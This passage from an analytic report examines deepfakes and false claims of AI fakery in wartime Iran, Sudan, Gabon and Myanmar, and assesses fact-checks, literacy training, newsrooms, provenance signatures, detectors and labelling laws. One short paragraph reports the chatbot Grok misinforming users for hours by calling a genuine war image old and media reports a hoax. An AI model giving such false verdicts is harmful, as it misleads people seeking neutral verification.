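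Alimardani and Rigot (2026) claim more broadly in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that, during the same weeks, parts of the population assumed after decades of official lies that the government was exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths, until they saw the consequences themselves. The evidence for this is thin. They cite the 2025 article, which follows a single resident and describes state news that understated the damage. Both accounts may be right, because a government can publicise its dead while insisting that the enemy's attacks are failing. But nobody surveyed Iranians during the blackout, so it is unclear how many disbelieved the deaths.

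Alimardani and Rigot also report that Iranians treated Israel's warnings of coming strikes as suspect by default. The warnings gave millions of people little or no time to leave. Some described the city vaguely or inaccurately, and others came in the middle of the night during the blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the real ones, so people had to guess whether a warning was manipulation or bombs were about to fall.

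Some illustrative numbers show how spoofed alerts can do harm even if nobody believes them. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a strike will hit her district tonight. She expects a warning before 80 per cent of strikes, and on only 2 per cent of nights without one. By Bayes's rule, a warning raises her estimate of the danger to:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.040 ÷ 0.059 = 68 per cent

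If false warnings become so common that she expects one on 40 per cent of nights without a strike, the same warning raises her estimate only to:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.040 ÷ 0.420 = 10 per cent

Most people would leave at 68 per cent, while many would stay at 10 per cent. A viewer can put off deciding whether a disputed video of a politician is real, but a resident who puts off deciding about a warning in effect stays.

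Foreign newsrooms could not reliably check the evidence either. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many dissidents, and Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of its gates blowing apart in what looked like a precise strike. Alimardani and Gregory report that the clip was probably AI-generated, partly because it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. It appeared on social media within an hour of the bombing, and outlets including Sky News and the BBC quickly shared it. The actual strike killed and injured prisoners, visiting relatives and people living nearby.

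Experts disagreed about whether a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, which Iranian state media released on 15 June, was real. It was a recording of a security camera's screen and had no metadata, the embedded details that can help to date and place a file. Specialists in WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which examines suspected AI fakes, found signs of generative AI and several physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and the forensics researcher Hany Farid found no conclusive sign of fakery. Investigators had separately confirmed the strike and the number of victims, but a person who hears that the video may be fake can easily conclude that the bombing was too.

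### Iran: the graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint American and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Alimardani and Rigot attribute the strike to the United States. Guardian Nigeria carried a video fact-check that confirmed a strike had hit the school and examined claims that an Iranian rocket had misfired and that the authorities had staged the tragedy. Full Fact noted soon afterwards that independent media had not been able to verify the details, although satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around a school in the city.

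On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Another X user claimed, in what he presented as a fact-check, that a picture of the same burial site came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the graves photograph to Araghchi's post, and further checks confirmed that it was authentic. The German broadcaster DW also found that a video of the attack on the school was genuine, despite a claim that it came from Peshawar in Pakistan.

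Iran's government had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as a foreign fabrication, and now its opponents dismissed the government's evidence in the same way. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iran released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels during the war, as Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. The children had died, but anyone who knew about the schoolbag picture had a fair reason to hesitate over the evidence of the graves.

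People who sympathised with the victims added to the confusion. Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026) examined a picture that seemed to show the children's funeral. The account that first posted the picture later disclosed that it had used AI. A fake image of a real event can help people who deny the event more than those who mourn it, because exposing the fake seems to confirm the denial.

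According to the European Broadcasting Union's article, Grok, the chatbot built into X, also misled people who asked it about a genuine image from the war. For hours it wrongly said the image was old and described media reports as a hoax. Readers who distrusted every newsroom and turned to Grok for a neutral answer were therefore misinformed.

Most of the people who could have testified about Minab were absent from the argument because the Iranian authorities had imposed another internet shutdown on 28 February, which cut connectivity to 1 per cent of its normal level. People abroad debated whether the graves were real, while most Iranians could neither answer them nor read the fact-checks that proved them wrong. Factnameh, the Iranian fact-checking organisation whose work EDMO's *The First AI War* presents, has to operate from Canada. It can publish there without the censors' permission,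 but a shutdown cuts it off from both its audience and its witnesses.

### Forensic evidence made to order

Some accounts went further than calling genuine pictures fake and produced what looked like scientific proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases. The first involved photographs that Erfan Kouchari took for a state-affiliated news agency after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. The Guardian and The Telegraph later published them. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" of the pictures, with coloured areas supposedly marking signs of AI, alongside output from two chatbots.

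The heatmaps were apparently fabricated. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed them, said that detectors of AI-generated images typically judge a picture as a whole, and that these maps did not pick out any meaningful flaw. Another expert, İlke Demir, thought that AI had generated the maps, because even their legend made no sense. Kouchari posted his original and edited versions side by side, with a caption saying that he expected no proof to satisfy his accusers. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. A forger would struggle to supply that kind of corroboration, but it did not stop the accusation from spreading.

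The second case began on 9 March, when The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be Iran's new supreme leader. An account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was "manufactured". It had tested a screenshot of an Instagram post using error level analysis, which looks for uneven compression within an image. A screenshot has its own compression patterns, so the test could not show whether the original photograph was fake. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression, but anlen and Alimardani judge that many Iranians abroad had already accepted the accusation.

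Their judgement is based on how the posts spread, since nobody asked the people who saw them what they believed. Still, it agrees with the Russian experiment on imitation fact-checks, in which the format made a story less credible whichever side used it. The accusations about Tehran cast doubt on pictures that seemed to help the Iranian government, and they appealed to people with good reasons to hate it. According to anlen and Alimardani, Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and no one had documented those deaths with resources close to those that state media devoted to victims of foreign strikes. People who had watched the state hide those deaths had some reason to doubt its pictures of other victims.

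### Sudan: a fake recording that many rejected for the wrong reason

Since April 2023 the Sudanese Armed Forces, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, have been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, compares how people on X responded to a fake recording and to a real one that a politician called fake. For each post, Mohamed took roughly the hundred most-liked text comments, removed those with profanity, and labelled the rest by whether the writer trusted the post.

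In March 2024, Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted a recording in which Burhan seemed to discuss attacks on civilians with his deputy chief of operations. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that the recording was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent expressed trust, which suggests that the public had good defences.

The reasons commenters gave are less encouraging. Mohamed attached between one and three themes to each distrusting comment. Distrust of the source made up 37 per cent of all the themes, and remarks that AI had made the recording made up only 10.3 per cent. These percentages are shares of themes, not of people. They correspond to 146 themes in 87 distrusting comments, so about 15 of the 87 mentioned AI or fabrication.

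Another 24 of the 87 disputed Gould's caption without rejecting the recording, and some defended what Burhan seemed to be saying. One commenter argued that the buildings he mentioned stood near military sites, so the army might as well use them. Counting these 24 and the 10 who trusted the post, about a third of the 106 commenters accepted the recording or at least did not question it. The headline figure of 82.1 per cent therefore measures hostility to the post, not how many commenters recognised the recording as fake.

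Commenters who accused Gould of serving Israel or the Rapid Support Forces reached the right answer without judging the evidence. The same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording of an army atrocity from the same account, and it would not have protected them from a fake posted by someone they liked. Mohamed similarly concludes that this apparent resistance gives a false sense of safety.

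### Sudan: a liar who got no dividend

In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI to generate a leaked recording of him and two associates expressing awkward views about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. In what he called a joint public statement, he argued that anyone could obtain samples of the men's voices and that it was now easy to imitate even the dead. Later investigation showed that the recording was authentic.

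Of 105 comments on Ardol's statement, 91.4 per cent distrusted him, 2.9 per cent were uncertain and 1.9 per cent, or two people, believed him. In the American experiments, a politician gained support, even among people from the opposing party, by calling a written report of a scandal misinformation. Ardol seems to have gained only ridicule. One commenter told him that someone with real influence might plausibly be targeted with a fake, but that he was a nobody.

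Low trust can therefore prevent a liar's dividend, as the probability model of the shooting video would predict. Ardol's critics already thought they knew what kind of man he was, and one wrote that his nature had been clear for so long that the recording hardly mattered.

But distrust of Ardol was only part of the reason. Converted in the same way, Mohamed's figures show that about 45 of the 96 distrusting comments argued that AI could not have made the recording, while 21 cited Ardol's reputation. These commenters pointed to inside jokes, local slang and two voices talking over each other, which they thought AI could not produce in 2023. That reasoning was sensible then but is much weaker now that synthetic speech has improved. If Ardol made the same denial today, he would still face people who despised him, but he could answer the technical objections more easily.

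### Sudan: the rumour of Hemedti's death

Sudanese audiences resisted some false claims of fakery more than others. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that every sign of life from him was AI-generated, a lookalike, a twin or a humanoid robot. Notable politicians endorsed the rumour, and Ardol's remark about imitating the dead alluded to it, although detection tools found no sign that the footage was synthetic. When Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour, 378 had since seen a video of Hemedti. Only 52.6 per cent of them thought it was real, and the rest disbelieved it or were unsure.

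Both cases came from the same country, at about the same stage of the war and with the same low trust in media, so distrust alone cannot explain why one denial failed and the other convinced so many people. The difference probably lies in who made the claim and what listeners wanted. Ardol was excusing himself. The rumour about Hemedti came from many people at once, and if true, it meant either his punishment or a quicker end to the war, which many Sudanese longed for. A third of the 557 people Beam Reports asked said they had been happy to hear that he was dead.

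A trusted newsroom might have settled the matter, but Sudan's state television had itself broadcast an AI-generated recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians. A member of the public had made the recording, and people had already identified it as synthetic before the broadcast. Beam Reports, the only Sudanese organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme, told Mohamed that many people accuse fact-checkers of bias. The programme attaches verdicts to false posts on Facebook, but people argued over the recordings of Burhan and Ardol on X, which Mohamed's interviewees found less cooperative. Rumours also spread through WhatsApp groups and by word of mouth, where fact-checks seldom follow, and several of Mohamed's proposed remedies address the limited reach of fact-checks.

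### What the most-liked comments leave out

The Sudanese percentages describe small sets of popular comments, not Sudanese opinion. Likes record only approval, so ranking comments by likes favours whichever camp is larger or more active under a given post. Suppose that 60 per cent of readers disbelieve a politician, 40 per cent believe him, and each side likes only its own comments. If both sides post the same number of comments and each side's likes are spread fairly evenly among them, a typical comment from the larger camp gets 50 per cent more likes than one from the smaller. The top hundred comments could then almost all express disbelief, even though 40 per cent of readers believed him.

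People who comment on a politician's post are also more political than those who only read it, and X's algorithm determines who sees it. Mohamed acknowledges both problems. Supporters who accepted Ardol's excuse without commenting would not appear in the data, and they may have been the audience he cared about. The 91.4 per cent figure is good evidence that his denial failed in public, but it is little help in estimating how many people he reassured in private.

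The comments also had no comparison group like the one in the American experiments. Without observing the same audience in the absence of the statement, we cannot know whether Ardol did worse by blaming AI than by staying silent.

### Gabon: the wrong question about a real video

President Ali Bongo of Gabon, whose family had ruled since 1967, disappeared from public view in October 2018. The government issued vague and sometimes conflicting statements while he received treatment abroad, and some people said he was dead. On 9 December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke but was in good shape. A video of Bongo giving his customary New Year's address appeared on 31 December.

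The video made matters worse. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo twice, argued that it was a deepfake because the eyes moved out of step with the jaw. Other critics noticed that Bongo blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Among the experts, Farid thought that something looked wrong and the detection company Deeptrace thought the video was genuine, but neither would give a definite verdict.

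Early on 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers announced a takeover on state radio. The coup failed within hours. Later accounts often link it directly to the deepfake theory, but the soldiers themselves did not. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said that Bongo's video address had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to do his job, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). Internet Without Borders, the digital rights group that first investigated the video, quotes the plotters' complaint in *Gabon* that others were putting on show a patient deprived of many of his faculties. They were therefore assuming that the man on screen was Bongo, whereas Moubamba said that the video was not genuine.

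Forensic analysis later supported the soldiers' assumption. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), published by Deeptrace in September, reported that the analysis had found no signs of manipulation and that Bongo had since appeared in public. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported the same result a few weeks later, nine months after the coup attempt. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's odd appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist, had already told Mother Jones in March that he thought the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke would explain the differences.

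The most important question for Gabonese people was how ill Bongo was, and even prompt image analysis could not have answered it. Under Gabon's constitution, a finding that the president was unfit would have made the head of the Senate interim president and required an election within 60 days. Reporters with access to Bongo, his doctors or the hospital could have found out how ill he was, but the government censored almost all the news sites that criticised its secrecy, withdrew the accreditation of Radio France Internationale's correspondent after he reported on Bongo's condition at a parade, and threatened Bloomberg with legal action for revealing that Bongo was in a British hospital.

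Most of those measures date from 2019, after the coup attempt, but they show what Gabonese journalists could expect if they tried to check the video. It is impossible to say whether the video brought the coup attempt forward. The soldiers could have been motivated by other grievances, such as half a century of rule by one family, and a video that openly showed the president's illness might have provoked them just as much.

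### Myanmar: a confession that looked false

In March 2021, weeks after Myanmar's army seized power, the military-run channel MRTV broadcast a confession by Phyo Min Thein, the detained chief minister of Yangon. He said he had given the deposed civilian leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, silk, dollars and gold bars. His lips and voice were out of sync, and many viewers called the video a deepfake or a clumsy edit. *Is this guy for real?*, an article on the South-East Asian news site Coconuts, collected their reactions the next day.

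Some viewers ran the clip through free online detectors. Tech Monitor reported that Deepware classed it as a deepfake with 98 per cent certainty, while Sensity classed it as genuine. Forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted could not be sure, but Gregory, its director, thought the visual flaws came from video compression. He thought it more likely that the army had forced the minister to confess and dictated his words. WITNESS (2021) later described the video as probably not a deepfake. No later forensic work has settled the question as clearly as forensic work did in the Gabon case.

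Viewers who shared the 98 per cent figure had misread it. Such a score reflects how closely a clip resembles the fakes in the tool's training data, and heavy compression can make a genuine broadcast resemble them. WITNESS concluded that open tools without guidance are "more dangerous than useful". Burmese journalists also had no quick way to reach a forensic expert. The rapid response force that examined the Borhan Street video in 2025 is meant to provide that access, but other analysts disagreed with it, which shows that access to experts does not guarantee an answer.

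The viewers were still right on the most important point, which was not to trust the confession. A prisoner's statement on his captors' television channel deserves little belief, whether or not the video is real. Their distrust probably limited the damage to Aung San Suu Kyi's reputation, although nobody measured it. It did not protect her in court, because the military government added corruption charges that built on the confession.

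People had good reason to suspect the video, but calling it a deepfake was a weak way to support that suspicion. A government can rebut the claim by showing that the man is alive, as happened when Bongo appeared in public, and then treat the whole suspicion as refuted. But Bongo was in fact ill, and Phyo Min Thein was a prisoner. Gregory also worried that if people assume any video can be fake, the army can dismiss citizens' recordings of its abuses in the same way.

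### When distrust protects people

The cases differ in what people were asked to believe, and in what it would have cost them to be wrong.

| Disputed evidence | What checkers found | How people responded | Main obstacle to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the Minab graves | Genuine | Some opposition accounts called it AI | Internet shutdown and official use of AI fakes |
| Recording of Burhan, Sudan | AI-generated | Most popular comments rejected the post, few because of AI | Limited reach of fact-checkers |
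| Recording of Ardol, Sudan | Genuine | Popular comments overwhelmingly rejected his denial | Limited reach of fact-checkers |
| Videos of Hemedti, Sudan | No sign of AI | Nearly half of 378 viewers disbelieved or were unsure | Politicians endorsed the rumour |
| Bongo's address, Gabon | No sign of manipulation | Some critics suspected a deepfake, and the plotters saw an unfit president | Official secrecy and censorship |
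| Confession in Myanmar | Probably genuine but forced | Many viewers called it a deepfake | The speaker was in military custody |

Distrust served listeners best when the speaker had an obvious interest in the claim and wrongly disbelieving it would do them little harm. Ardol wanted to escape embarrassment, and Myanmar's generals wanted to discredit a rival. Someone who wrongly disbelieved either would have suffered little. The Israeli military also had an interest in what Iranians believed, but an Iranian who disbelieved a true warning could die. Discounting whatever an untrustworthy party said, which served the Sudanese commenters well, was therefore dangerous in Tehran.

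This makes it hard to call low trust either a strength or a weakness of a whole country. Myanmar's viewers benefited from the scepticism towards captured media that Peißker and colleagues recommend. The man in Sattar Khan had no better source, and his distrust of the authorities seems to have made another doubtful story more credible to him, as with some members of the Russian focus groups.

The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. The only systematic count is the Sudanese study's count of comments. Much of the material on Iran and Myanmar comes from people at WITNESS, who know the cases well but also campaign for wider access to detection tools. As with the European and American cases, the evidence probably leaves out denials that succeeded completely.

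### Outside verifiers and delay

Outsiders sometimes checked evidence quickly. WITNESS assessed the Burmese confession within a day, and foreign journalists confirmed the Minab photograph during the war. But a finding helps only if it reaches people before they act on their doubt. Gabon's forensic result came months after the soldiers had acted, and the checks on Minab circulated abroad while almost all Iranians were offline. Aviv Ovadya, a disinformation researcher, told MIT Technology Review that proving something is real is different from getting the public to believe it.

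Courts are slower still. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a case in which a commander before the International Criminal Court is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the audio. Even if this claim doesn't persuade the judges, it can delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts, reduce the weight the judges give to the recording, and give the commander's allies something to repeat in public. The fake recording of Burhan purported to capture such an order, so any Sudanese commander who later faced a genuine recording could cite the fake as proof that forgers had done this before.

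## Which safeguards work, and what they need from their surroundings

Safeguards against distrust campaigns have to give people reasons to doubt fakes and to believe genuine recordings. A safeguard that simply makes people warier leads them to believe fewer fakes but also to doubt more genuine recordings. Most researchers have tested safeguards only against false content, so a safeguard that did well in their tests may not protect real evidence.

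### Fact-checks and warnings

Online experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong measured both effects in autumn 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 6,127 people to a control group or one of six groups that saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news reports about misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

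The researchers also designed an alternative version of each message that they hoped would do less collateral damage. The alternative fact-check focused on the claim instead of whoever made it. The alternative tips taught people to recognise biased reporting instead of falsehoods, and the alternative news report added that misinformation is not widespread. The table shows the change in perceived accuracy compared with the control group.

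| Message | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming the source | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | No clear change |
| Fact-check of the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tips on spotting bias | No clear change | −0.10 | No clear change | −0.16 |
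| News report on misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | No clear change | −0.13 |
| The same report with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | No clear change | −0.14 |

The alternative versions did no better overall, perhaps because about a third of participants did not notice how their message differed. No message had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was much younger. Only fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the United States. In Poland, the news report without context worsened discernment.

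Whether such a message does more good than harm depends on how much of what people see is false. The American fact-check that named its source lowered belief in false claims by 0.352 points and in true claims by 0.106. If a share *f* of the claims someone sees is false, the gain and the loss balance when:

0.352 × *f* = 0.106 × (1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.106 ÷ 0.458 = 0.23

By this rough measure, the fact-check makes people more accurate overall only if more than 23 per cent of the claims they see are false. For the ordinary news report about misinformation, the threshold is 47 per cent. For most people, the share of false claims is far lower. The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they may not be. When a politician calls a genuine recording fake, the message only reduces accuracy, because it makes viewers slightly less likely to believe the recording.

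All the effects in the United States, good and bad, had disappeared a week later. The harm from a single warning therefore seems short-lived, but a campaign can issue a new warning every day. None of the messages changed trust in institutions much.

Later work mostly agrees about the side effect. *Rhyme or reason* (2025) cites several studies in which traditional media literacy lessons made people more sceptical of true and false information alike. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) notes that fact-checks and warning labels reduce belief in false stories, often modestly, and that people often keep drawing conclusions from a claim after it has been corrected. It also found that conversations with AI systems reduced false beliefs but did not leave people better at judging new claims.

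A fact-check can also confirm that something is real, as Alt News and DW did for the evidence from Minab. False denials call for this kind of fact-check, but the three-country experiments did not test it. The fact-checker needs access to the evidence, and readers need some independent reason to believe the fact-checker, since the Russian experiment on pseudo fact-checking showed that the format alone persuades people whichever side uses it.

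### Teaching people to judge for themselves

Training may help people spot fakes without making them distrust real images, if it is designed to do both. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on AI-generated images with 1,200 Americans: written tips on common errors, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. Participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved their ability to spot fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images, whereas earlier lessons of this type had made people worse at recognising real ones.

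Tips about errors go out of date as generators stop making those errors. Someone with access to the newest models would need to update the lessons regularly, and anyone who learned them in 2025 may now be overconfident.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried teaching persuasion strategies, which change more slowly. They analysed 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organisations had examined in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabrication in all of the 15 most common languages.

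Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a briefing, with a reminder that true claims use persuasion too. When they tested the briefing on language models without the reminder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling true claims from false ones because it rated the true ones as less believable. With the reminder, the model rated true claims as more believable and false ones as less believable.

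The results for people were weaker. In an experiment with 749 American adults, participants rated their belief in true and false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap between the two ratings was 0.23 points wider among those who received the full briefing than among those who received none, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on subjects the participants found unfamiliar (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and close to zero on familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09.

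People therefore improved only by believing false claims less, and Geissler and colleagues likewise aimed only to preserve trust in real images. Neither kind of lesson gives a viewer a reason to believe a genuine recording that a minister has just called AI-generated. In 2024, Goldstein and Lohn suggested teaching the public how the liar's dividend works, so that people would be more suspicious of convenient denials. Nobody seems to have tested this carefully, and it could hurt people whose denials are true, such as Michal Šimečka in Slovakia.

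Following the news regularly may have some of the same effect. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) repeated in France and Germany an earlier study in which following the news made people more aware of true and false stories and less likely to believe the false ones. It surveyed 3,395 people twice and, judging by its title, found the same benefit. That benefit presumably depends on the news being honest, which French and German audiences have more reason to expect than viewers of Russian state television do.

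### Independent journalism

The best evidence on how a trusted newsroom fares when people learn to fear fakes is a German experiment. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the respected Munich newspaper that broke the Panama Papers story. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two online quizzes, assigned at random. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other showed three pairs of real pictures and asked which countries they came from.

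Readers got 28 per cent of the answers right on the AI quiz, compared with 88 per cent on the geography quiz. The AI quiz left them more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and slightly less trusting of all six listed outlets. Campante and colleagues put the average fall in trust at 0.05 standard deviations, although the abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* gives 0.1.

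Trust fell unevenly, which helped the newspaper. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.019 from about 2.90, or less than 1 per cent. Trust in X fell by 0.031 from about 0.24, or 13 per cent. Campante and colleagues use a model to explain why a newspaper can gain from this. In the model, readers want accurate news and every outlet is somewhat noisy. AI adds noise everywhere, but a good outlet can filter some of it out.

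Suppose a newspaper has a noise level of 2 and social media has 4, making social media twice as noisy. If AI adds 2 to both, the levels become 4 and 6, and social media is only 1.5 times as noisy. If the newspaper filters out three quarters of the added noise, its level rises only to 2.5, and social media becomes 2.4 times as noisy. Readers then trust the newspaper less than before but have more reason to choose it over social media.

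Their behaviour fitted this account. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the paper's website about 2.5 per cent more often than those who had taken the other quiz. The difference faded within a couple of weeks. After five months, about 3 per cent of the AI-quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 per cent of the other group. The amount they said they would pay for news did not change. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample found no difference in concern or trust.

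The experiment does not show that a newspaper can win trust this way, because about 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed and almost all gave the paper the highest trust rating. Heavy readers made about 0.26 more visits a day, while light readers showed no measurable change. A warning about fakes seems to send people back to a source they already rely on. If so, it could also send loyal viewers of a captured broadcaster back to that broadcaster, which would be the worst outcome in a dispute over a genuine recording.

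*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a follow-up trial of about 100,000 subscribers that finished in October 2025. A larger trial can measure small effects on loyal readers more precisely, but it will not settle the question about credibility, which would require giving the same quiz to readers of outlets with different reputations. Hungary would be a good place to start, because Telex and the public broadcaster have very different audiences. A trial should also include a disputed recording, because Campante and colleagues measured visits and subscriptions, not whether readers believed the newspaper when it authenticated something.

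### Watermarks, signed records and detectors

Newsrooms and the public have three main kinds of technical help, and each answers a slightly different question.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | What the absence of one shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A participating company's model made or edited the file | Little | The forger uses a model without one |
| Signed record | Who or what device signed the file, and which edits it records | Little, because most genuine footage has none | Someone strips the record or films a screen |
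| Forensic detector | The file resembles known fakes | The file shows no known signs of fakery | Compression, new generators, unfamiliar languages |

Watermarks helped French fact-checkers expose AI-generated pictures of the riots, but they do almost nothing to refute a false claim that real footage is fake. A minister who makes that claim can say the forger used a downloadable model that leaves no watermark, so the absence of one doesn't prove the footage is real.

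Signed records suit this problem better because they offer positive evidence that something is real. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for them. A camera attaches a cryptographic signature to a picture's metadata when it takes the picture, and editing software can add each change to the history. Anyone can then check whether the file still matches its record. Goldstein and Lohn explain that even cropping or brightening a picture would alter or remove the original signature, and that some cameras can test whether they are photographing a real scene or a screen.

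The record survives only if every company that handles the file preserves it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, point out that it depends on wide adoption by camera makers and platforms, and that someone can defeat it by re-recording the footage or removing its metadata. By January 2024 the standard's backers included Canon, Nikon, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and the Associated Press, so footage from large newsrooms was most likely to benefit.

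The most disputed footage often comes from bystanders, who filmed much of the police violence in Catalonia. Bystanders with older phones won't be able to sign their footage, and if signing becomes normal, officials may treat a missing signature as evidence of fakery. A record of where and when someone filmed could also endanger people who document abuses under repressive governments. Finally, a signature identifies a source but doesn't show that the source is honest. Myanmar's military channel, for example, could have signed the chief minister's confession, and it would have passed every technical check.

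Forensic detectors look for traces that generators leave. By 2024, the best ones scored well over 90 per cent on collections of known deepfakes, but Goldstein and Lohn warned that new generators and specially designed edits could fool them. Compression is also a problem, and may explain why public tools gave contradictory results on the Myanmar confession.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that half of the disputed recordings a newsroom receives are fake. On a clean file, its detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine recordings. After a messaging app has compressed the file, it flags 60 per cent of fakes and 30 per cent of genuine ones. The chance that a flagged recording really is fake would be:

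Clean file: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05) = 95 per cent

Compressed file: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.30) = 67 per cent

When the detector clears a recording, the chance that it is fake is 10 per cent for a clean file and 36 per cent for a compressed one. A newsroom that knew only the clean-file figures would publish wrong verdicts far more often than it expected. People in wars usually share footage through messaging apps, which compress it, so the detector would be least reliable in places where other evidence is hardest to get.

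Fact-checkers in Sudan work with recordings that existing detectors handle poorly, so Mohamed asks for detectors that understand Sudanese dialect. Smaller languages generally lack good detectors too. Even with good tools, experts can disagree, as they did over the Borhan Street video, so a country also needs people who can explain a disagreement to the public.

### Labelling duties and laws against fakes

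The European Union's AI Act includes duties to label AI-generated content. Loth and colleagues note that the Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, impose the same kinds of duty whether the content is a false medical claim or a cloned voice used in fraud. Labels mostly restrain people who follow the rules. Accounts that reposted the French picture of the elderly couple left out its AI flag, and a forger with a downloadable model can make fakes without labels. Labeling fakes also does not help anyone prove that a real recording is genuine.

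*Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, presents Germany as an example of early regulation but finds that platforms comply unevenly. Before the 2025 election, a network that behaved like pro-Russian operations put the logos of Deutsche Welle, the BBC and Sky News on AI-altered videos. Its 48 core accounts drew 2.5 million views, mostly in languages other than German. Such a network may aim to damage the reputation of German democracy abroad, where German law and newspapers have less influence.

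CIVICUS also treats it as a sign of resilience that 88 per cent of Germans feared foreign manipulation. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because readers who became more worried also trusted the news less, and fear is useful only if people know where to check what they read.

Laws against falsehoods carry a different danger when the government decides what is false. Singapore's 2019 law lets officials order corrections to online content. In May 2023 they ordered the independent site Asia Sentinel to correct a report on alleged state harassment of critics. The site published the correction notice beside a statement that it stood by its story. The authorities then told internet providers to block the site. In October 2024 Singapore's parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections.

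CIVICUS found almost no confirmed electoral deepfakes in Singapore's 2025 campaign, and says it is unclear whether there were few or whether nobody independent was looking for them. Singapore's large outlets are highly trusted but have little editorial independence. If a minister called a genuine recording fake, the law would let the government order corrections to reports that contradicted the minister. There is no evidence that the government has used the law this way to defend a claim that a recording was made with AI.

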